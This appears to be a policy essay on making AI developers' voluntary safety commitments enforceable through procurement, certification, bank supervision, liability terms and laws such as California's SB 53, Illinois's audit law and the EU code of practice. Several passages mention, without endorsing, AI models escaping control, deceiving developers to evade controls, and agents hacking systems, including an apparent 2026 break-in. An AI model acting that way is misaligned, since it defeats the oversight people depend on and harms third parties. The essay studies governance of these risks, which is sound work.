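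Corporate buyers can ask suppliers for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assesses the effects of its systems, tests them and deals with its own suppliers. Auditors from a certification body check that the organisation has these processes and follows them. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers and sets its own testing criteria, so the certificate shows that a developer has a process for testing models but little about how dangerous any particular model is.

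NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no certificate. It advises organisations to monitor any pre-trained model they build on and to involve independent assessors, or at least staff who did not develop the system. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a risk. CAISI measures the same kind of danger, but the document does not advise buyers to ask for CAISI's results.

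| Instrument | What it covers about the model | Who checks | Government test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | Integrity, training data, independent assessment | The supplier itself, or the buyer | Not mentioned in the alliance's descriptions |
| Shared Assessments SIG | AI questions in recent editions | The buyer | Questions available only under licence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer's processes for testing and assessing impact | An outside certification body | Not required |
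| NIST framework | Monitoring of pre-trained models, independent assessors | Nobody in particular | Not required |

A bank that wants to know about government testing will therefore probably have to add its own question. If enough banks added one, it could spread quickly, because the standard lists draw on one another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework among the sources for the alliance's matrix.

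### Why regulated buyers ask

Banks ask their suppliers more questions than most companies do because a bank remains responsible to its regulator for work it outsources. American banking agencies set this out in joint guidance in June 2023. They told banks to investigate suppliers before signing, monitor them afterwards, and negotiate contract terms on audits, security incidents and subcontractors. The guidance does not itself have the force of law, but bank examiners review how banks manage their suppliers and can order improvements.

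The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk came closer to the hypothetical question by telling banks that vendors should provide test results showing that their products worked as expected. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes this guidance as effective and widely adopted. The Federal Reserve was mainly concerned with mathematical models that estimate things like credit losses, so it wanted results showing whether a model did the bank's job accurately, whereas CAISI's tests measure what a model could do for an attacker.

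European Union law goes further by prescribing contract terms. Since January 2025, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm's contract for technology that supports important functions must let the firm and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier. A European bank can tell a reluctant vendor that the law requires these terms, so it has a stronger negotiating position than a retailer that merely wants them.

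Australian regulators have addressed frontier AI most directly. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a sample of the largest firms and wrote to the industry on 30 April 2026. It found that their risk management was "failing to keep pace with the scale, speed, and complexity of AI adoption". According to Mondaq, APRA was concerned that boards relied too heavily on vendors' materials without independently questioning AI-specific risks. APRA also found that contracts often lacked protections covering audits and changes to the model. The reporting duty in the hypothetical contract covers model changes.

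The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, followed with an open letter on 8 May. ASIC required firms to put the letter before their board and risk committee, so directors can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the warning. In June and July the two regulators held nine meetings with more than 380 organisations, including technology suppliers that neither regulates. On 27 August they published a joint paper telling firms to concentrate on shared dependencies where one supplier's failure could affect many customers.

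The Australian regulators could do this without a new AI law. Their joint paper refers firms to CPS 230 on operational risk and CPS 234 on information security, two standards that already bind every firm APRA supervises. CPS 230 covers important service providers and requires firms to have tested ways of leaving them. Directors also have a general legal duty of care. According to Mondaq, they may rely on information from others only if they independently assess it and the reliability of its source. A director who accepts a developer's safety brochure without asking who checked it may therefore be failing in that duty.

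Financial regulators mostly want banks to stay open and keep customers' money and data safe. A bank therefore has good reason to ask whether a model breaks into systems without permission, but little reason to ask whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The Australian joint paper warns of "unintended actions and outcomes" from increasingly autonomous agents, a risk similar to the one covered by the Accord's promise that models will not hack systems in unintended ways. A bank's questionnaire is more likely to reinforce that promise than the Accord's commitments on biological and chemical threats.

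### The payment-card precedent

The payment-card industry shows how far private contracts can spread a safety requirement. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks published a common security standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). No statute required shops to follow it, but a shop can accept cards only through a bank that belongs to the card networks. The bank's agreement with the networks makes it responsible for its shops' compliance, so it requires compliance in its contract with each shop. Under the standard, the shop must obtain written commitments from any service provider that handles card data for it, and check the provider's compliance at least once a year.

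Penalties can be passed along the same chain of contracts. In 2014 the restaurant group P.F. Chang's discovered that hackers had stolen about 60,000 of its customers' card numbers. Mastercard charged the company that processed the restaurants' payments, Bank of America Merchant Services, about $1.9 million, most of it to compensate banks for fraud. The processor used its contract to pass the whole bill on to P.F. Chang's, which paid so that it could keep taking cards.

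P.F. Chang's then claimed the money from its cyber insurer. In 2016 a federal judge in Arizona ruled that the insurer did not have to pay, partly because the policy excluded liabilities that the restaurant group had accepted by contract. Bloomberg Law warns that insurers may also reject AI claims under ordinary exclusions for contractual liability, so an AI vendor that promises its customers a tested model may have to pay out of its own funds if the promise is false.

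Some states turned parts of the card standard into law within a few years. In 2007 Minnesota banned shops from keeping certain card data after a sale and required violators to reimburse banks after a breach. Nevada passed a law in 2009 requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS, and in 2010 Washington let banks recover some of their costs from careless businesses. The Nevada and Washington laws also protect compliant firms from some claims, an early form of the safe harbour now appearing in AI proposals.

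However, many companies complied only on paper or for a short time. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 27.9% of organisations in its 2019 sample had maintained full compliance. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million of its customers' cards. Yearly checks would probably work even less well for AI models, which change more often.

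The card networks had two advantages that AI buyers lack. Almost every shop needed Visa and Mastercard, so a handful of companies could impose one standard on nearly all shops. The banks in those networks also paid for much of the fraud, so they had a direct interest in enforcing the standard. The harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack may fall on someone with no connection to anyone who bought the model.

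Cloud platforms are probably the closest equivalent in AI. Between January and September 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its cloud providers, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Amazon and Google could refuse to sell any model that a government body had not tested before release. But both hold shares in Anthropic, and Google also sells its own models, so they would have to enforce the rule against companies they profit from.

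### Answers that buyers cannot check

A supplier that wants a sale has an incentive to answer "yes" on a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register includes a self-assessment for AI Hub, a product that helps insurers automate tasks such as handling claims. The alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) describes the questionnaire as a set of yes-or-no questions. Registration at this level is based on self-assessment, so the listing doesn't show that the supplier's answers are correct. Rescana notes that the alliance's older cloud questionnaire also has a space for justifying each answer, which helps buyers with the time and expertise to read the justifications.

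Professional buyers doubt what suppliers tell them. In a 2020 survey by the security firm RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 81% of respondents said that at least three-quarters of their suppliers claimed perfect compliance, but only 14% were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements. RiskRecon benefits from such doubts because it sells outside checks of suppliers. Still, a self-assessment can be very wrong, as was the security score that MORSECORP gave the Pentagon.

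A developer could also truthfully answer "yes" to the bank's question about government testing even if the model did very badly in the tests. Some of the results may be classified. The bank could ask whether the developer fixed any serious problems before release, but the developer might refuse to answer or be legally unable to.

Test results don't always have to be secret. In late 2024 the American and British AI institutes published joint accounts of their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Developers could share confidential results the way suppliers already share security audits, by showing the report to customers that promise to keep it secret. CAISI could also give developers a short letter confirming the model's version and the date of the test. The letter would let a buyer catch a false answer about when the test took place without revealing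 anything useful to an attacker, but the buyer would still have to trust the developer about the result.

### Who can negotiate

Small customers usually have to accept a developer's standard terms. The hypothetical vendor got a matching representation by asking for one, but a real vendor with 200 employees is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to add a promise about CAISI. According to ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*, Anthropic's commercial terms include an indemnity under which the customer agrees to cover certain costs for Anthropic. Its terms for education customers let it end a customer's access "at any time at its sole discretion" if it believes there is misuse.

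Even Anthropic's largest customers have limited power individually. ITPro reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, and that the top five made up about a quarter. Together, though, customers could do great damage by leaving. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) suggests that Anthropic must pay for computing power whether or not demand lasts, while its customers can leave at any time.

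Some evidence suggests that customers react to a developer's terms. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which the blogger thezvi considers slow by the company's standards. He mentions problems with data retention in its Fable model as one possible reason, alongside stronger competition from OpenAI. If that is right, some customers left or spent less because of how Anthropic handled their data, but this doesn't show that they would do the same over a missing biosecurity test.

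A threat to leave is also weak if the customer can't carry it out. In a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, cited by ITPro, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service. APRA found that some firms used a single AI provider for several purposes and had little evidence that they could replace it. The Australian requirement to test exit arrangements could make safety questions more effective, because a bank that has practised switching models can leave a supplier whose answers are unsatisfactory.

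Some changes are outside even the developer's control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A clause requiring ten days' notice of a change would have given customers at most a legal claim, and many contracts excuse suppliers that must obey a government order. A tested alternative would have helped a bank much more than a strong notice clause.

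### Caps and uncapped indemnities

Liability caps limit what a buyer can recover even if it proves its case. But Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often including the cost of defending a lawsuit. Without a cap, the amount owed could exceed everything the customer paid.

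The effect of such a promise on safety depends on the losses it covers. Software companies usually reserve their most generous indemnities for copyright and patent claims, and Anthropic began offering its commercial customers protection against copyright claims in early 2024. If its uncapped indemnities follow that pattern, a bank would have much better protection against a copyright claim than against a false statement about CAISI. A buyer with enough influence could ask the developer to extend the indemnity to false statements about testing, or at least to raise the cap for them. In the hypothetical chain, removing both caps would let the bank recover its $5 million from the vendor, which could then try to recover it from the developer.

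Anthropic has warned investors that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents' actions, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. A cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. If an agent running in the bank's software broke into a third party's computers, the third party could sue the developer for the full loss, but it would have to prove negligence or some other wrong because it has no contract with the developer.

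An uncapped promise protects a buyer only up to the amount the supplier can pay. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, so it could cover most claims without insurance, although it also owes hundreds of billions of dollars in future computing bills. The 200-person vendor might go bankrupt after one large judgment. Bloomberg Law suggests that companies' contracts require AI suppliers to carry insurance as well as provide indemnities. For the bank, the insurance could be worth more than an unlimited promise from a vendor with little money, as long as the policy doesn't exclude AI or liabilities that the vendor accepted by contract.

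## How voluntary commitments enter legislation or delay it

The most direct way to make a promise enforceable is for a legislature to penalise breaking it. Several American states and the European Union have passed laws that cover much of what AI companies had already promised. Lawmakers have used four techniques: making a company follow its own published policy, requiring or recognising outside audits, protecting firms that follow a named framework, and accepting a voluntary code as a way to show compliance. But a promise can also persuade people that a statute isn't worth fighting for, and economists have modelled when that happens.

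### Publishing a safety policy and following it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes large developers publish a safety policy and penalises them if they don't follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

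GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of these models have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report with each new model and reporting serious incidents. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

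A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of unreleased model weights. The company decides what to promise on each topic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company that promises 30 days of testing before every release breaks the law if it releases a model after only ten days. There is little to enforce in a framework that relies on the vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

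Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. If the developer in the earlier example skips a $20 million audit that it promised in its own framework, and a court counts one violation, the fine is at most a twentieth of what the developer saved. Breaking the promise is then cheaper than keeping it, even if detection is certain. A court might count more than one violation, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

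OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, and people disputed whether the company's framework required extra safeguards for the model. The law could have changed that dispute because it lets the attorney general ask a court to decide such a question, though the court would probably rule long after the release.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds and the same ten topics, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers. Before a large developer can operate a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement with this office identifying its main owners and contacts. The office can write further reporting rules.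 California gave its enforcers no comparable budget or rule-making power.

### What SB 53 copied, dropped and added

California's lawmakers wrote in the statute that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice". They concluded that reporting should be mandatory because not all developers gave the public enough consistent information. New York's lawmakers repeated this finding almost word for word. The voluntary practice also gave lawmakers in both states a model for their legislation.

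| Earlier promise | Duty in SB 53 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework with risk thresholds (Seoul) | Publish one and comply with it | Copied, with a penalty |
| Stop if risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated (Seoul) | Describe how the company reviews safeguards when deciding to deploy | Dropped |
| Test models, partly with independent experts (White House) | Summarise risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement | Reduced to disclosure |
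| Publish what systems can and cannot do (White House) | Publish a report with each new model | Copied in part |
| Secure model weights (White House) | Describe security practices for unreleased weights, and follow them | Company sets the standard |
| Share risk information with governments and other companies (White House) | Report critical incidents and internal-use risks to the state | Copied for the state, dropped for companies |
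| Let outsiders find and report flaws (White House) | None, though the public can report critical incidents to the state | Dropped |
| Mark AI-generated content (White House) | None | Covered by a separate California law |
| Research societal risks (White House) | None for developers | Dropped |
| None | Justify material changes to the framework within 30 days | Added |
| None | Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Added |
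| None | Protect employees who report dangers | Added |

SB 53 leaves out the promise to stop, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul text. A company that makes this promise in its own framework must keep it while it remains there, but can remove it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. xAI gave no reasons when it weakened its promise to notify law enforcement. It would now have to explain a material change of that kind, although the statute doesn't require the explanation to be good.

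The rule on false statements covers more than the framework. If a large developer falsely claimed that an external auditor had checked its controls under the Accord, California's attorney general could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The rule exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Unlike the FTC in a deception case under the FTC Act, the attorney general wouldn't have to show that the statement would affect a consumer's choice of product.

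SB 53 covers less hacking than the Accord does. A developer must tell California about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the statute defines critical safety incidents mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and public accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face describe nothing on that scale. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if its models had deceived the company to evade its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The Accord's promise that models will not hack systems in unintended ways covers much smaller intrusions, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

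New York also moved towards existing practice. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final version and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed amendments with lawmakers, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amendments also removed the ban on release.

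In both states, lawmakers first passed a bill that could have blocked an AI model's release and ended up with one that requires disclosure. Voluntary frameworks may have made that compromise easier by giving the governors a moderate alternative that the leading companies already followed. The record doesn't show how much the frameworks influenced either governor, and both governors also faced heavy industry lobbying.

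California's version is spreading. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Connecticut has since passed a law with the same computing and revenue thresholds and similar whistleblower protections.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes significantly further than the two earlier laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them. Most of its other provisions resemble California's, and it uses the same thresholds. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and annual audit requirements begin a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes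 that this leaves about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law requires.

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
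2. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read it on the premises and restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency agency.

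A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. As in California and New York, only the attorney general can sue. An unfavorable audit does not automatically lead to a penalty, but the attorney general can use it as evidence that the developer broke its own framework, which is a separate violation.

The Illinois statute requires an audit of a developer's compliance with the framework and reporting rules. An auditor who thinks the developer's risk threshold is recklessly high can therefore still find that the developer complied. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit more broadly, with auditors examining "model risks and mitigations".

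The Accord's signatories promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires it. They could use the extra year to develop methods that also satisfy the statute. The main difference is that under the Accord the auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, while Illinois requires the findings to be published.

An auditor's independence may be hard to define. After the Hugging Face break-in, the non-profit METR investigated using about $400,000 worth of computing services that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Illinois lets developers pay their auditors, so free computing for an investigation might be acceptable there. But its statute doesn't define "financial interest", and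 an auditor that depends on a developer for expensive access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Recognised auditors in California

California has taken the opposite approach by preparing to recognise auditors without requiring any frontier developer to hire one. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models. The state's Government Operations Agency must act by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reports.

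The legislature weakened SB 813 considerably before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) says that, as of July, the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for exceptionally safe systems. BSA, a trade association for software companies, writes that amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state standards, and made clear that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* says that the law still creates the commission, but BSA's account is more specific. BSA welcomed the changes but still called a state framework for verifiers "premature".

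The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the result "a voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer can ignore it without penalty. But with a register, an insurer could require an assessment by a registered verifier, or a bank could ask for one in a contract, without having to judge for itself which auditors are competent.

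AB 1405 has a similar gap. The 2025 version that the California Legislature analysed defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires. According to a July 2026 committee analysis of SB 813, California lawmakers had proposed several independent auditing requirements but enacted none. AB 1405's register will therefore matter most if a later law requires audits.

### Safe harbours for following a framework

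Texas created a safe harbour in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers and deployers of AI in Texas, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. It prohibits a few intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties reach $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and $200,000 for one it could not.

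Under Texas law, a company can avoid liability if it finds its own violation in one of several ways, including adversarial testing. It can also rely on an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. NIST published the profile as voluntary guidance, and Texas did not add a penalty for ignoring it, but following it can now help a company avoid a penalty for violating the Texas law.

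Suppose a company's internal review finds that its chatbot has violated the Texas law. If the company also has a working risk programme based on the NIST profile, it has a defence against the attorney general. The internal-review defence would not help if a newspaper found the violation first, even if the company had followed the profile. The law therefore rewards companies for looking for problems as well as for having a policy. It doesn't protect them from negligence suits by injured people. The abuses it prohibits also have little to do with the catastrophic risks that frontier developers promised to test for.

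A safe harbour can make companies more careful only if they would otherwise face liability. If its standard is too easy to meet, careless companies can escape liability too. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some injury claims, so a lenient certifier could have left victims without compensation. The final law has no such defence.

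Legislators can remove a safe harbour before companies can use it, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI law gave a defence to companies that corrected violations and followed the NIST framework or a similar one. According to the law firm Akerman, the state repealed that law before it took effect, under pressure from politics and a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined. Colorado passed a smaller law in its place.

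California, New York and Illinois also let companies follow federal rules in place of some state ones. In California and New York, officials may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to their own rules. A company that chooses this option breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Voluntary federal guidance can therefore become binding on a company that opts in. Illinois extends the option to its whole law, but only if the federal document also requires independent audits. The Accord would not qualify because it contains no rules on reporting incidents.

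### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and lets them show compliance by following a voluntary code. Every developer must document its models and have a policy for respecting copyright. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

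The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but has to show the Commission that it meets each duty in some other adequate way.

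The code's first 26 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list. Mistral had never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but the code requires it to write one and give it to the Commission's AI Office if any of its models poses systemic risk. The full document can stay confidential.

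Signatories to the safety chapter make the promise that California dropped. They agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it. They also agree, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office can now challenge those criteria.

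The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them. It said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith during that time. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

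For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California. The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, so leaving the code or breaking a commitment under it doesn't automatically make a company liable. But a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

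| Law | Who has the main duties | Key dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
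| California SB 813 | Verifiers that seek recognition | State agency to act by 1 January 2028 | None for a developer that hires no verifier |
| Texas AI law | Developers and deployers of any size | 1 January 2026 | $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers presumed covered above 10^25 operations | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

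### How self-regulation can forestall a statute

These laws show promises entering legislation, but not how many laws companies avoided by making promises. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies could avoid laws this way. In the model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to pay to organise a political campaign. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law should be. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by cutting pollution just enough that it isn't worth the cost to citizens.

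A simplified version shows how this works. Let *V* be the value that supporters place on the protection a statute would give them, *S* the value of the protection that companies already provide voluntarily, *q* the chance that a campaign succeeds, and *K* its cost. Supporters campaign when

*q* × (*V* − *S*) > *K*.

As an invented example, suppose a statute would be worth $100 million to its supporters, and a campaign for it would cost $30 million and have a 50% chance of success. Without any self-regulation, the expected gain is $50 million, so they campaign. If the companies adopt controls worth $40 million to the supporters, the statute would add only $60 million. The expected gain falls to $30 million, which no longer exceeds the cost, so the supporters don't campaign and the companies avoid the stronger statute.

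If a serious accident raises the chance of success to 80%, the same campaign has an expected gain of $48 million, and the companies must offer controls worth $62.5 million to prevent the campaign. The model therefore predicts that companies will promise more when a law becomes more likely or campaigning becomes cheaper.

Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on toxic chemical releases in American states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, on the theory that people who already belong to a group can organise more easily. Companies cut their releases more in states with higher membership. This supports the claim that companies respond to political pressure, but it's weaker evidence that the cuts prevented laws. States with many conservationists may also have had stricter officials or customers who cared more about pollution.

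Maxwell and colleagues compared states with different levels of political pressure, while King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members and found that members cut emissions no faster. Both studies would be right if the threat of a law made companies cut emissions and joining the programme did not.

Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which forestalling a law benefits everyone, because companies provide some protection and nobody has to pay for a political fight. That conclusion depends on the public getting the protection it was promised. People could measure toxic releases, but an AI company might discourage a campaign for legislation with a promise that it secretly doesn't keep. A factory is also unlikely to remove cleaner equipment when the political pressure ends, but an AI company can quickly rewrite its safety policy.

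A promise by European carmakers probably delayed a law. In 1998 their trade association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the EU held off on setting a binding limit. The average in 2008 was still above 150 grams. In 2009 the EU adopted a legal limit of 130 grams, phased in from 2012, with financial penalties for manufacturers that exceeded it. Because the promise included a number and a date, the companies could not plausibly claim to have kept it, which probably made the law easier to pass.

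### The Accord and Congress

The Accord fits parts of this model. The companies signed it during a wave of state lawmaking, and the external audit they promised resembles the one Illinois had made mandatory less than three months earlier. They said only that codification may make sense over time, and did not name a date, a bill or an event that would lead them to support legislation. They can therefore oppose every proposal while still praising legislation in principle.

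Congress has not made frontier safety testing compulsory. The FRONTIER Act is still pending, and opponents in the Senate blocked a separate bill for mandatory review of AI models in September 2026. The companies signed the Accord that same month, but this doesn't show that their promises held up either bill. The president had already disclaimed mandatory licensing in his June executive order, and many bills fail in the Senate for reasons unrelated to voluntary commitments. Better evidence would be senators citing the Accord as their reason for opposing a bill they had previously supported.

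The model is less useful for explaining why some companies ask for binding rules. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued in 2024 that outside testing should develop through trial and error before becoming a legal requirement. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". He wanted qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also let evaluators publish their concerns, subject to confidentiality rules. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules three months later.

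A company that expects states to legislate anyway may prefer one federal law to several different state laws. It may also want rivals to bear the same costs. Neither motive appears in the simple model, which treats companies as a single group facing a single legislature. American developers face Congress and fifty state legislatures, and a promise that satisfies one may not satisfy the others. The 2023 and 2024 commitments did not prevent the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and lawmakers in California and New York expressly cited the voluntary frameworks as a reason to act.

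So far, voluntary commitments in the United States seem to have shaped state laws more than they have prevented them. They may have done more to delay federal legislation, but there is too little evidence to tell. The signatories' response to the next federal bill requiring external audits should provide some, because they have already promised to hire auditors. If they keep that promise, the law would add little beyond requiring them to publish the results and penalizing them if they stopped the audits. Opposition from a signatory would therefore suggest that it objects to one of those two provisions.

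## What happens to commitments when the government changes

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the federal government before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, which ended the requirement immediately and didn't need a vote of Congress. The voluntary arrangements from Biden's presidency have lasted longer, although Trump's officials have changed their purpose and made their results harder to see.

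### What survived the revocation

The 2023 White House commitments formally remain in place. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not change that. But the officials who had obtained the commitments were gone, and their successors had little reason to ask about them. In March 2025 Anthropic removed its Biden-era commitments from its website. When the Midas Project pointed this out, the company said it still stood by them.

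The AI Safety Institute also survived. It had no statute of its own, but its parent, NIST, did, so the revocation removed some of the institute's assignments without abolishing it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Britain's Labour government had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, so American party politics can't fully explain the shift towards national security.

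### Why the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived

The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST said then that the tests would build on Biden's executive order on AI, but the agreements were separate documents between the institute and each developer. Revoking the order did not cancel the agreements, and neither side withdrew.

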